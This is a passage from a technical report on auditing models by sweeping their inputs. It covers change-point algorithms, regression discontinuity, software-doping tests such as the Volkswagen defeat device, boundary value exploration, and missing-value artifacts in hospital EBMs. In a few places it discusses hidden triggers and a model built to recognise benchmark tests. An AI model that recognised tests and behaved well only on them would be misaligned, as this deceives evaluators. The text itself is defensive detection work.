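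where $\beta$ is a penalty for each added change. A simple choice of cost is the sum of squared distances from the segment's mean. The saving from a split is then exactly $C_\tau^2$. In the ten outputs above, the cost falls from 0.626 to 0.001, a saving of 0.625, which is the square of 0.79.

Binary segmentation can miss a band because it adds splits one at a time. Suppose ten outputs are all 0.2 except the fifth and sixth, which are 0.7. Fitting one level to all ten gives a total squared error of 0.40, and the best single split lowers this only to 0.333. If each split carries a penalty of 0.1, that reduction is too small to justify the split, so the search stops. Two splits together would have reduced the error to zero for a total penalty of 0.2.

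Penalised segmentation avoids this by minimising the total over all possible sets of changes:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m+1}\text{cost}(\text{segment } i)+\beta m,$$

where $m$ is the number of changes. A sweep of 101 outputs has $2^{100}$ possible segmentations, so the algorithm can't try them one by one. Instead it builds up the answer from the left. Let $F(s)$ be the lowest achievable total for the first $s$ outputs, and start with $F(0)=-\beta$. If the last change before $s$ comes after output $t$, everything up to $t$ must already have the best possible segmentation, so

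$$F(s)=\min_{0\le t<s}\bigl[F(t)+\text{cost}(y_{t+1:s})+\beta\bigr].$$

In the band example with $\beta=0.1$, $F(4)$ is 0 because four equal outputs need no change. $F(6)$ is 0.1, with a change after the fourth output. $F(10)$ is 0.2, with the last change after the sixth output. Tracing back from there recovers both edges of the band.

Killick and colleagues added a pruning step and named the result PELT, for Pruned Exact Linear Time. With squared-error cost, the algorithm can discard a candidate $t$ for good once

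$$F(t)+\text{cost}(y_{t+1:s})\ge F(s),$$

because from then on a last change at $s$ will always do at least as well as one at $t$. In the example, after six outputs the candidate $t=0$, which means no change so far, stands at $-0.1+0.333=0.233$. That is above $F(6)=0.1$, so the algorithm never considers it again. Under certain conditions the running time grows only in proportion to the length of the series. One of these conditions is that longer series contain more changes, so a long curve with a single jump benefits less.

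The result depends heavily on the penalty $\beta$. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) mentions an extension of PELT that solves the problem for a whole range of penalties. An inspector could use it to see which jumps disappear as soon as the penalty rises and which persist.

### When a slope looks like a jump

Now suppose the ten outputs climb steadily:

0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65

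There is no jump here, but the two halves have means of 0.30 and 0.55, and the scan statistic is about 0.40, half its value for a real jump of 0.50. The location is also meaningless, because on a straight line the two means differ by the same amount wherever the scan splits it. The result therefore depends only on the weights, and the location is always the middle.

Longer sweeps make this worse. The straight part of the loan curve, which climbs from 0.20 to 0.80 over 101 queries, scores 1.52. Querying the same line at 1,001 incomes raises the score to 4.75. The significance test doesn't prevent this, because it assumes the series has no trend. For any straight line of 101 points, $R$ is 4.33, more than three times the threshold. The slope doesn't affect $R$ because it scales the numerator and $\hat\sigma$ by the same factor. PELT also reports false changes on a straight line when each segment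 has to be level. With a penalty of 0.2, it divides the loan line into three segments and reports two changes.

A suspected jump can be tested by fitting a sloping line to the data on each side of it and comparing the two lines' values at that point. Economists use this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to estimate the effect of a rule with a cutoff. For example, if a school gives extra teaching to everyone who scores below 215 on a test, pupils just below and just above 215 should be similar, so a jump in their later results at that score suggests that the teaching had an effect.

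Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019), in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, set out the procedure. The analyst first chooses a bandwidth $h$ and ignores all data further than $h$ from the cutoff $c$. They usually give the remaining points triangular weights, $K(u)=1-|u|$ with $u=(x_i-c)/h$, so that points near the cutoff count most. They then fit a line to the points above the cutoff by choosing $a$ and $b$ to minimise

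$$\sum_{x_i\ge c}K\!\left(\frac{x_i-c}{h}\right)\bigl(y_i-a-b(x_i-c)\bigr)^2.$$

The fitted $a$, written $\hat\mu_+$, is the height of this line at the cutoff. A separate line fitted to the points below the cutoff has height $\hat\mu_-$ there, and the estimated jump is $\hat\mu_+-\hat\mu_-$.

Applied to the ten-point examples, with the cutoff midway between the fifth and sixth queries and equal weights for simplicity, this gives:

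| Outputs | Difference between the means | Gap between the lines |
|---|---|---|
| The jump | 0.50 | 0.505 |
| The ramp | 0.25 | 0 |
| The ramp with 0.30 added to its last five values | 0.55 | 0.30 |

Both lines through the ramp reach 0.425 at the cutoff, so the false jump disappears. In the last row, the difference between the means includes the effect of the slope as well as the jump, while the lines recover the jump of 0.30 exactly.

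Fitted lines can still suggest a false jump when the curve bends. Suppose the output follows the smooth S-shaped curve $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and the inspector queries it at ten evenly spaced points from −4.5 to 4.5. At $x = 0$, the left line gives 0.36 and the right line gives 0.64, which suggests a jump of 0.29 where there is none. Querying at smaller intervals helps here, as it does with a steep slope. If the ten queries lie between −0.45 and 0.45, the apparent jump shrinks to 0.001.

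Economists can't narrow the window so freely. For a fitted line, the expected squared error of the estimate is roughly

$$B h^4+\frac{V}{nh},$$

where $B$ reflects the curvature and $V$ the noise. A narrower window reduces the first term but leaves fewer people in it, which increases the second. With a model that always gives the same answer to the same query, $V$ is zero and the inspector can add as many queries near the cutoff as they like. They should make the window as small as the input allows.

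### Searching for thresholds nobody has specified

Standard regression discontinuity analysis requires the analyst to know the cutoff in advance (Jakubowski, Somanchi and colleagues, 2023, *Exploiting Discovered Regression Discontinuities to Debias Conditioned-on-observable Estimators*), but an inspector looking for a hidden rule doesn't know it. Herlands, McFowland and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Local Regression Discontinuity Design Discovery*, built the first general method for finding unknown cutoffs in data. They wanted to find natural experiments for economists, but searching for a hidden rule is much the same task.

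The method first fits a smooth curve, such as a polynomial, to all the data. Around a jump, this curve runs too high on one side and too low on the other, so the program searches for jumps in the residuals, the differences between the data and the curve. For each data point, it takes a neighbourhood of the nearest points, splits it into two groups in many ways, and computes how much more likely the residuals are if the two groups have different means than if they share one mean. If the noise level is the same throughout the neighbourhood, the logarithm of this likelihood ratio equals $C^2/2\sigma^2$, so the method is equivalent to a cumulative-sum scan of the residuals.

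To set a threshold, the program generates many artificial datasets from the smooth curve plus noise, runs the whole search on each, and records the highest score. With 1,000 artificial datasets, a score in the real data is significant at the 5 percent level if it exceeds at least 950 of these highest scores. The threshold accounts for the number of places searched because each artificial search also picks its best result from thousands of candidates.

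Herlands and colleagues tried this on records of 2.2 million visits to US emergency departments to see how the share of patients with private insurance changed with age. Insurers stopped covering most people under their parents' plans at 19 and full-time students at 23, and earlier economic studies had used those ages as cutoffs. The search found breaks at 19 and at 23 years and 3 months. It also found one at 16 years and 10 months and a weaker one at 25 years and 4 months, which the researchers suggest may be worth investigating. A smooth curve that fits badly at those ages could produce the same pattern. Binary segmentation on the same data found breaks at 18, at 19 years and 1 month, at 22, and at 26 years and 8 months, so it found the first known cutoff but missed the second.

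If the smooth curve is too stiff, ordinary bends remain in the residuals and look like jumps, and if it is too flexible, it follows the jump and hides it. Herlands and colleagues therefore rule out deep neural networks as the background model. Even a straight line through all ten outputs of the jump example absorbs much of the jump, leaving average residuals that differ by only 0.12 between the halves, instead of 0.50. The residuals of the two points right next to the jump still differ by 0.42, so a search in small neighbourhoods does better.

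The method also works with several inputs at once. In data on 2,606 pupils, it searched over both age and test score, located the cutoff at a score of 215, and attributed the break entirely to the score. In simulations, it became less accurate as it searched over more inputs. *Automated Detection of Causal Inference Opportunities* later extended the idea to thresholds that apply only within a subgroup, which resemble a jump that appears only for one postcode. *Bayesian regression discontinuity design with unknown cutoff* (2024) treats the cutoff's position as unknown, so its estimate of the effect accounts for uncertainty about where the cutoff is.

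### What counts as noise in a sweep

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance were at work. A tabular model that always returns the same answer to the same form involves no chance, but a statistical program will still compute a p-value from its outputs. An ordinary t-test between the two halves of the ramp gives a p-value of about 0.001, although the ramp has no jump. The test treats the spread of the outputs around each mean as noise, but this spread comes entirely from the slope, and repeating the ten queries would return the same ten numbers. The standard confidence intervals for regression discontinuities have the same problem, because Cattaneo and colleagues derive them for data from repeated random sampling.

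Strictly speaking, the noise level of such a model is zero, so even a difference of 0.0001 is significant. The usual penalty in PELT also stops working. A common choice, the Schwarz or Bayesian information criterion (BIC), sets the penalty to $p\log n$, where $p$ is the number of parameters that each change adds. That formula applies to a cost based on the likelihood, which measures squared errors in units of the noise variance. In plain squared-error units, the penalty is $p\,\sigma^2\log n$, which is zero when $\sigma=0$, so PELT would report a change at every tiny movement of the curve. The inspector therefore has to decide how large a jump is worth reporting.

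One reasonable way to test for a jump is to compare each change with the usual change on the curve, as with the loan model's spike at 4,400. In the jump example, the median difference between neighbouring outputs is 0.02 and the largest is 0.50, or 25 times as much. In the ramp, every difference is 0.05, so the ratio is 1. This ratio separates the two cases much better than 0.79 against 0.40. Averaging five outputs on each side protects against noise, but without noise it only mixes the slope into the result. The test also needs a minimum step size, because on an almost flat curve even a negligible step can be a hundred times the median. Rounding causes such steps when a model reports probabilities to two decimal places, which turns a gentle slope into a staircase with steps of 0.01.

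Even with a deterministic model, some uncertainty remains because the inspector tests only a sample of backgrounds. If the inspector draws 149 applications at random from the lender's files and finds a jump in three of them, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share of applicants the jump affects runs from about 0.4 to 6 percent.

A language model's answers are also noisy when it samples its words at random. Suppose the inspector asks the same yes-or-no question 50 times with one year in the prompt and 50 times with the next year, and the model answers "yes" 15 and 35 times. The difference is 0.40 with a standard error of about 0.09, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The inspector would need nearly 1,400 answers for each year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from 30 to 35 percent at the 5 percent significance level. If the provider reveals the probability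 that the model assigns to "yes", the inspector can use that instead of sampling. Longer answers also require a measure of how much two sets of texts differ.

The scan is useful again when answers are sampled. On each side, sampling ten answers for each of five years gives as many answers as sampling fifty for a single year, and it covers more of the range. But averaging over five years can again make a slope look like a jump, so the inspector needs to fit lines here as well.

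### How sure can one be of the location?

When the outputs are noisy, the inspector may want a 95 percent confidence interval for the jump's position. Many classical methods give only a best estimate, and the intervals that others give are often valid only in the limit of very long series. *Fast and Optimal Inference for Change Points in Piecewise Polynomials via Differencing* (2023) calls such intervals "problematic to interpret in practice", because nobody can guarantee that a finite series is long enough.

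Hore and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal changepoint localization*, present a method called CONCH that works for series of any length and needs no assumption about the shape of the noise. It does assume that the series has exactly one change, and that the values on each side of it could equally well have come in any other order. For each candidate position $t$, the method shuffles the values before $t$ among themselves and the values after $t$ among themselves. If $t$ is the true change, the original order should look like any other shuffle. The user chooses a score $S_t$ that is high when $t$ looks plausible, and the p-value is the share of shuffles $\pi$ that score no higher than the original data $y$:

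$$p_t=\frac{1}{|\Pi_t|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi_t}\mathbf 1\{S_t(\pi(y))\le S_t(y)\},$$

where $\Pi_t$ is the set of all such shuffles. The 95 percent confidence set consists of every $t$ with $p_t>0.05$.

For the ten outputs with the jump, the score can be minus the largest rise that the scan still finds within either side. If the true change came after the fourth output, the right-hand side would contain one low value, 0.20, in the first of six places. Shuffling puts it there one time in six, so $p_4$ is 0.17 and position 4 stays in the set. If the change came after the third output, the right-hand side would contain two low values, in the first two of seven places. Shuffling puts them both there one time in 21, so $p_3$ is 0.048 and position 3 drops out. The same happens on the other side, so the confidence set is {4, 5, 6}.

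On the ramp, the same calculation returns a set containing only position 5, so the result looks more precise for a change that doesn't exist than for a real one. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because a slope violates its assumption that the order within each side is arbitrary. An inspector could subtract a smooth curve first, as Herlands and colleagues do, but then the guarantee holds only to the extent that the curve is right.

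*Interval Localization for Multiple Change-points with Error Rate Control* (Wei, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers curves with several changes, where a search program reports intervals that seem to contain a change and the analyst wants to test each one. Testing on the same data is invalid because the program picked these intervals on the basis that the data there looked like a change. The method therefore gives the odd-numbered observations to the search program and reserves the even-numbered ones for the tests. A correction for multiple testing then keeps the expected share of false intervals below a chosen limit. With a language model, the inspector has a simpler option, which is to ask the model the same questions again after the search and test only the new answers.

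Wei and colleagues also assume that observations within a change-free interval all follow the same distribution, so a slope again counts as a change. Other methods allow for slopes. *Narrowest Significance Pursuit* (2020) looks for the shortest stretches of data that no single linear model can explain, and guarantees at a chosen overall confidence level that every stretch it reports contains a change. *Fast and Optimal Inference for Change Points in Piecewise Polynomials via Differencing* does something similar for segments that follow polynomials. Both suit a sweep better than methods that assume flat segments. But a bend, where the slope changes without a jump in the output, also counts as a change in the linear model, so the inspector still has to measure the gap at each reported location.

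### How well the algorithms do on real data

The most influential comparison is by van den Burg and Williams (2020), in *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*. They collected 37 real series, such as oil prices and the GDP of various countries, and had five people mark the abrupt changes in each without seeing dates or names. They then ran 13 algorithms and a baseline that always reports no change. The main score, F1, combines precision $P$, the share of reported changes that match a human mark to within five positions, and recall $R$, the share of human marks that the algorithm finds:

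$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

These are some of the average scores on the single-variable series. "Tuned" means the researchers tried many settings and kept the best one for each series.

| Method | F1, default settings | F1, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Binary segmentation | 0.698 | 0.873 |
| PELT | 0.674 | 0.864 |
| Bayesian online detection | 0.662 | 0.886 |
| At most one change | 0.653 | 0.773 |
| Always "no change" | 0.645 | 0.645 |
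| Kernel change-point analysis | 0.124 | 0.686 |

At default settings, nine of the 13 algorithms scored below the baseline and none was significantly better than it. Part of the reason is the scoring, which counts the start of every series as a change that every method has found. A method that reports nothing therefore has perfect precision, and if the annotators marked one real change, its recall is one half and its F1 is 0.67. But van den Burg and Williams also take the result as a sign that many algorithms report a large number of false changes. The tuned scores show only what is possible in principle, because choosing the best settings for each series requires already knowing where the changes are.

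Two larger comparisons from 2026 broadly agree. Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis*, tested 12 methods on speed measurements from three large software systems, with 1,500 series annotated by 14 experts. The average F1 was 0.70 with default settings and 0.90 after tuning. Binary segmentation performed best overall. At default settings, kernel change-point analysis flagged almost every point and had a precision of only 3 percent. Tuning raised its precision to 86 percent. Series length was the best predictor of accuracy. The researchers suggest that longer series offer more places for a false alarm, which would apply to long sweeps too.

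In *TSB-SEG*, Chavelli, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 26 algorithms on 592 time series, mostly from motion sensors and industrial machines. PELT, binary segmentation and a method that merges neighbouring segments from the bottom up shared first place in the average ranking. Their performance depended strongly on the penalty and was best when it was about eight times the standard BIC value. With badly chosen settings, they could do worse than a simple reference method that reports at most one change.

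Disagreement among human annotators limits what such scores mean. In *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026), 11 annotators marked 5,781 changes in 174 series. Of these changes, 22 percent were each marked by only one of the series' annotators, and only 24 percent were marked by all of them.

These benchmarks use measurements taken over time, and none includes the outputs of a queried model. Their results still suggest that binary segmentation and PELT are sensible first choices for an inspector, and that the penalty deserves more attention than the choice of algorithm. But the rankings are of little use for judging how well an algorithm finds spikes. Van den Burg and Williams taught their annotators to distinguish change points from outliers, which are single stray values, so an algorithm may lose points for reporting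 an isolated spike, even though that spike could be the trigger in a sweep.

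## What has the same idea found in ordinary software?

A change-point algorithm can show where a curve changes, but somebody still has to decide how large a change is acceptable. Software engineers have faced the same decision when testing ordinary programs whose code they could not read. Some wanted to catch manufacturers whose products behave well only during official tests. Others wanted to find where a program's behaviour switches, because programmers often make mistakes there.

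### Emission software that recognised the official test

For more than ten years, carmakers sold diesel cars with software that cleaned the exhaust properly only under test conditions. In *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) put the number of cars in the millions and blame the way the authorities tested them. When the scandal broke, the European Union relied on a single test, the New European Driving Cycle. The car stood on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a prescribed speed for each of 1,180 seconds, and the rules also fixed the air temperature. A program can easily recognise such a precise pattern.

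Volkswagen's engine software was a defeat device. According to D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017), in *Is your software on dope?*, it worked as expected only in or very close to the test conditions, and otherwise the car polluted heavily.

A defeat device is a backdoor in reverse, since the Volkswagen software behaved well on a rare driving pattern and badly on ordinary roads. It is much easier to find than a backdoor because the regulations describe the pattern, so an inspector only has to test driving patterns close to it. In the loan model example, this would be like knowing from the start that the spike is at 4,400.

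D'Argenio and colleagues use the broader term "software doping" for functions that a manufacturer hides in a product to favour some party against the interests of the user or society. Their examples include printers that refuse compatible ink from other brands. They also describe a software update that disabled iPhones repaired by unauthorised shops, which looked deliberate but turned out to be a glitch. Because intent is hard to establish, their formal definitions cover only behaviour.

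### A definition of clean software

Their simplest definition requires a program to give the same output for the same standard input, whichever compatible accessory the owner uses. This works for printers, but Volkswagen's software would pass, because the official test is the only standard input and the car behaves well on it. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore extended the requirement to inputs near the standard ones. A program $P$ that always gives the same output for the same input is robustly clean if, for every standard input $i$ and every other input $i'$,

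$$d_{\text{in}}(i,i')\le\kappa_i \;\Rightarrow\; d_{\text{out}}\bigl(P(i),P(i')\bigr)\le\kappa_o.$$

Here $d_{\text{in}}$ measures the distance between two inputs, and $d_{\text{out}}$ measures the distance between two outputs. The requirement applies to inputs within $\kappa_i$ of a standard input, and it allows the output to change by at most $\kappa_o$. The researchers call the standard inputs, distance measures and thresholds together a contract. If outputs vary from run to run, every possible output for one input must be within $\kappa_o$ of some possible output for the other.

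This definition allows the same difference in output at every distance up to $\kappa_i$, whereas a Lipschitz bound limits the slope between any two inputs. The definition can therefore catch a change that involves no jump, as a toy engine from the same paper shows. The throttle $t$ runs from 0 to 2, and the official test covers only settings up to 1. Emissions are $t^3$ divided by twice the dose of cleaning fluid. The honest program injects a dose of $t^2$ at every setting, so emissions are $t/2$. The doped program injects only $t$ once the throttle passes 1, so emissions there are $t^2/2$.

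Both formulas give 0.5 at $t=1$, so the doped curve gets steeper where the program switches but doesn't break, and a search for jumps would find nothing. At full throttle ($t=2$), the honest engine emits 1 and the doped one emits 2. With $\kappa_i=2$ and $\kappa_o=1$, the honest program is clean because no two of its outputs differ by more than 1. The doped program fails because its outputs at $t=1$ and $t=2$ differ by 1.5.

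Real exhaust can also hide an abrupt switch in the software. Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019) point out in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* that even if the software abruptly reduces the cleaning, the gas concentration in the exhaust still changes continuously, though rapidly.

### Driving a slightly altered cycle

They tested the definition on a Nissan NV200 Evalia with a Renault diesel engine. The output was nitrogen oxides (NOx) emitted per kilometre. They set $\kappa_i$ to 15 km/h, so a test drive could depart from the official speed by up to that much at any second, and $\kappa_o$ to 180 mg/km. With the car on rollers, a driver then drove the official cycle and two variations of it. One variation raised the acceleration in one phase of the urban part from 0.94 to 1.5 m/s². The other added $5\sin(0.5t)$ km/h to the official speed at second $t$, so the car sped up and slowed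 down about every 13 seconds.

| Cycle | NOx (mg/km) | Difference from official cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 180 | – | reference |
| Harder acceleration | 204 | 24 | pass |
| Added wave | 584 | 404 | fail |

The wave more than tripled the emissions, although the driver stayed within 14 km/h of the reference drive. The car emitted slightly less carbon dioxide than on the official cycle, so the increase probably did not come just from burning more fuel. But this does not prove that anyone installed a defeat device, because the researchers chose the contract themselves and the wave also made the engine accelerate more often. Their reference value also differed from the car's data sheet, which they attributed to a lack of calibration.

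Biewer and colleagues proved that a clean system passes every test their algorithm can generate, but a system that passes them all may still be doped. This is because part of the definition of a clean system concerns all the outputs the system could have produced, and a tester sees only one run at a time.

A human driver who reaches the right speed two seconds late can appear to be far off the cycle. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2020) extended the definition to allow for small shifts in timing as well as in value.

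The 2019 variations were hand-picked, but in 2023 Biewer and colleagues used a program to search for the worst cycle. Driving thousands of cycles would be impractical, so they recorded a few ordinary road trips in two Audi A6 diesels and built a simple predictor from them. It took a speed and acceleration and returned the average NOx recorded under similar conditions. The program then made random changes to the official cycle, kept the speed within 15 km/h of the original, and favoured changes that brought the predicted emissions closer to breaking the contract.

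For the 2020 car, the predictor gave 86 mg/km on the official cycle and 182 on the worst one found. That increase of 96 exceeded the tolerance of 88, so the car failed. For its 2021 successor, the figure rose from 9 to 11 even after 100 separate searches, which was within the tolerance of 40. These are predictions, and the researchers left driving the two cycles to future work.

### Scoring people instead of exhaust

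The same paper applies the idea to programs that score people, such as applicants to a university. Here there is no official test cycle to compare with, so each actual applicant serves as the reference. A function $f$ also replaces the two fixed thresholds, so that the permitted difference in score can depend on how different two applicants are. A program is fair to an applicant $i$ if, for every possible applicant $i'$,

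$$d_{\text{out}}\bigl(P(i),P(i')\bigr)\le f\bigl(d_{\text{in}}(i,i')\bigr).$$

An older definition of individual fairness used a straight line for $f$, which is the Lipschitz condition again. Biewer and colleagues object that a straight line that permits a small local jump must also permit the same rate of change over a long range. Suppose a university allows a difference of 5 points between applicants whose grades differ by 0.1. A straight line would then allow 50 points for a whole grade, while a curved $f$ could allow 5 points for 0.1 and only 15 for a whole grade.

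For a given applicant, their monitor searches for an invented counterpart that breaks the limit by as much as possible. In a hypothetical example, it flags three of 4,096 applicants to a doctoral programme. One of them faces rejection, but an invented applicant who is identical except for attending the university ranked one place lower would get through. The officer in charge investigates and finds that most students at her university are students of colour. In this report's terms, a sweep over university rank has a jump at her university's rank, and the officer needed outside information to interpret it.

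The second applicant's score turns out to be far too high for his record, and the officer rejects him. The third would have been accepted with either score. The example shows how a person might use the alarms, but it can't show how often they would be right. The monitor can miss unfair cases when it runs out of time. It may also raise a false alarm by comparing a real applicant with an implausible one, and the researchers accept some of these because a competent officer can dismiss them.

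### Boundary value exploration

Software testers have long chosen test inputs on either side of a boundary, such as the last valid date in February and the day after it. Traditionally, they worked out the boundaries by hand from a specification. *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search* (Feldt and Dobslaw, 2019) proposed finding them automatically with a measure modelled on the derivative of a function. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) named the approach and aimed it at programs whose specification is incomplete or missing.

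For two inputs $a$ and $b$, the measure is

$$\frac{d_{\text{out}}\bigl(P(a),P(b)\bigr)}{d_{\text{in}}(a,b)}.$$

A high value means that close inputs have very different outputs. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto, 2022) illustrates this with a short program that turns a byte count into readable text. It measures the distance between two outputs as the difference in their length in characters.

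| Inputs | Outputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 99,948 and 99,949 | 99.9 kB, 99.9 kB | 0 |
| 99,949 and 99,951 | 99.9 kB, 100.0 kB | 0.5 |
| 99,949 and 99,950 | 99.9 kB, 100.0 kB | 1 |
| 999,949,999 and 999,950,000 | 999.9 MB, 1.0 GB | 2 |

The second and third rows cross the same boundary, but the closer pair scores higher, so maximising the ratio narrows the search to the boundary's exact location. Counting characters is fast and works for any output, but it is crude because "approved" and "rejected" both have eight letters, so their distance would be zero.

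Dobslaw and colleagues searched four small programs in two ways. The simpler method, random sampling, picked random inputs and compared each with its immediate neighbours. The other, bisection, took larger and larger steps from a random input until the output changed, then repeatedly halved the gap to find the boundary. In ten-minute runs on the byte program, bisection found 57 of the 58 known boundary pairs on average, and random sampling found 12. On a program that builds calendar dates from three numbers, random sampling found almost five times as many pairs, but bisection found more kinds of boundary.

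The byte program has no unit above the exabyte, so it returned "1000.0 EB" and then crashed on slightly larger inputs. The date program accepted a year of about 758 trillion and returned a date with an impossible month. Adding one to the input year made the output year negative. A program that classifies body mass index went from "underweight" to "obese" when the weight of a person 26 centimetres tall rose from one kilogram to two. One kilogram is a small change for an adult, but it doubles the weight of this hypothetical person.

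Many other results were of little use. Of the 58 pairs in the byte program, 33 were places where a negative number gained a digit, such as −9 to −10, which appeared because the researchers measured distance by length. A program that calculates body mass index values produced nearly 228,000 pairs, which the researchers had to group into five clusters before they could review them. None of the four programs had a formal specification, so the researchers could not formally determine which boundaries were faults.

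Later work tries to make the results more varied and easier to understand. *SETBVE* (2026) keeps an archive of pairs sorted by type of behaviour, because a search that maximises a single score may keep returning to the same kind of boundary. *Understanding on the Edge* (2026) addresses the difficulty testers often have in justifying why a pair matters. In its study, 27 software professionals rated explanations that the language model GPT-4.1 wrote for twenty pairs.

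### Applying these methods to trained models

*Automated Boundary Identification for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Dobslaw and Feldt, 2024) extends the search for boundaries to classifiers, and *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities in a deep learning system's output to guide the search. An ordinary program's output often can't guide the search this way, because it may stay the same right up to the boundary. A classifier's probabilities usually shift as an input approaches an ordinary boundary between two classes, but they would not shift as it approaches a spike at a single income.

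An evaluator could borrow from doping tests by starting with inputs on which a model is known to behave well. A published benchmark could play the role that an official driving cycle plays in those tests. The evaluator could change a number or a name in each question and measure how much the quality of the answers falls. A large drop could mean that somebody built the model to recognise the test, but it could also mean that the model had memorised the benchmark.

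The two thresholds can also catch a model's smooth reliance on a feature, which a search for jumps misses. If the lender decides that 200 words of staff comment may change the approval probability by at most 0.05, the loan model that learned to favour long comments fails, because 200 words change its approval probability by 0.40.

Searching a fast predictor instead of the real system, as was done with the car, is poorly suited to finding hidden triggers in language models, though it could save money when every answer is billed. Data from ordinary use probably doesn't include the trigger, so a predictor built from it would have no example to learn from. A predictor that averages over similar inputs would also flatten a narrow spike.

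All of these verdicts depend on how much change is permitted. With a tolerance of 20 mg/km instead of 180, the Nissan would also have failed the test with harder acceleration, and with 500 it would have passed both. For the Audis, Biewer and colleagues took the tolerances from the gap between the legal limits for laboratory and road tests, which was 88 mg/km for the older car and 40 for the newer one. An inspector of a loan model has no such limits to use, so before running the sweep they have to agree with the lender on how much an extra 100 in monthly income may change the model's output.

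## Does the search expose data-coding artifacts?

The search has exposed real coding errors, most clearly in hospital data. Chen and colleagues found two in the curves that models had learned for heart rate and blood oxygen. In both cases, staff had skipped a measurement or not recorded it because the patient seemed healthy, and someone had then filled in a number. Artifacts can also arise without missing data. In language models, they can come from how the program splits numbers into pieces.

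### How an explainable boosting machine gets its curves

Chen and colleagues used explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which are additive models whose shape functions come from decision trees. Training starts from the same prediction for everybody. The program then fits a small tree to the remaining errors, using only one input, such as age, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the shape function for age. It does the same for each of the other inputs in turn, and cycles through them all many times. *InterpretML* (2019), which describes the software, explains that the fraction is kept very low so that the order of the inputs doesn't matter.

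Because the trees' outputs change only in steps, the finished curve amounts to a table of intervals, or bins, with one score for each:

$$f_j(x_j)=\sum_k \theta_{j,k}\,\mathbf 1\{b_{j,k}<x_j\le b_{j,k+1}\},$$

where the $b_{j,k}$ are the edges of the bins and $\theta_{j,k}$ is the score of bin $k$. When the model predicts a probability, the scores are in log-odds. A score of 0.22 therefore multiplies the odds by $e^{0.22}$, or about 1.25. The program shifts each curve so that its average over the training records is zero, which means that a positive score marks a value with above-average risk.

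An EBM may also include a few terms that depend on two inputs together. A single curve for one of those inputs then no longer shows its effect for every value of the other, so the inspector also has to look at the heatmaps for those pairs.

### A normal heart rate with a raised risk

One of the EBMs predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Its curve for heart rate was high below 30 beats per minute and above 125, as a doctor would expect. Between 38 and 125, which covers the normal range, the curve was flat at 0.22, so a normal heart rate raised the predicted risk of death.

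No patient in the data had a recorded heart rate in that range. Heart rate was missing for 91 percent of patients, and the dataset coded it as 0. Chen and colleagues concluded that these patients had normal heart rates. The model therefore gave a heart rate of 0 its lowest score, −0.04. Entering a patient's true heart rate of 70 instead of 0 would raise the predicted odds of death by about 30 percent.

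The clue here was that the model's output was flat, but at the wrong level, for heart rates from 38 to 125. A program looking only for jumps would not have reported this stretch. It might have reported the change between 0 and the lowest real heart rates, and an inspector who followed that up would have found the missing values. Ordinary accuracy tests also miss the error, because test records from the same source have no heart rates between 38 and 125.

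Chen and colleagues repaired the model by hand, lowering the curve between 38 and 125 to about its level at 0. They say this gives a similar result to spreading the patients with missing heart rates evenly over that range and retraining. The edit changes no predictions on the training data, since no one there falls in the edited range. But it assumes that the missing heart rates were normal, which the curve alone can't confirm. *GAM Changer* (2021) presents a program for such edits. In one example, a doctor uses it to make the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia rise gradually between ages 81 and 87.

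### A dip at the average

The other error concerned the P/F ratio, which measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen from the air into the blood. A low ratio means impaired lungs, and a ratio around 1,000 means healthy ones. In MIMIC-II, a public collection of intensive-care records, 60 percent of patients had no measured ratio. Clinicians often pinch a fingertip and watch how quickly the colour returns, and if it returns quickly, they don't measure the ratio. The missing ratios were filled in with the average of the measured ones, 323.6. The EBM's curve for the risk of death dips sharply at that value.

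Editing the curve can't fix this error, because two very different groups of patients share the single score at 323.6. As with the blank incomes in the loan example, there are so many filled-in cases that they almost entirely determine the score. Raising it would correct the predictions for the few patients with a real ratio near 323 but make the predictions for the many healthy ones badly wrong. Chen and colleagues instead recommend giving missing values their own code, such as −1, which requires changing the data and retraining the model. Overall accuracy gives little reason to retrain, because the model is already right about most patients in the bin.

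Whether the dip appears depends on the type of model. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared several kinds of additive model on the same intensive-care data. The dip, which they place at 332, appeared in the EBM and in a model built from flat pieces. A smoothing spline couldn't follow such a narrow dip, and its distorted curve underestimated the risk for everyone between 300 and 600. Its AUC was still 82.8 percent, against 83.4 for the EBM. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

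Tree-based models can also produce jumps that aren't in the underlying relationship. In the real data, the EBM's curve for systolic blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225, and Chang and colleagues think this is because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds. They then replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones generated from a smooth curve. The tree-based models still showed an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175. The curve from the real data is therefore weak evidence of a treatment effect, though there may still be one.

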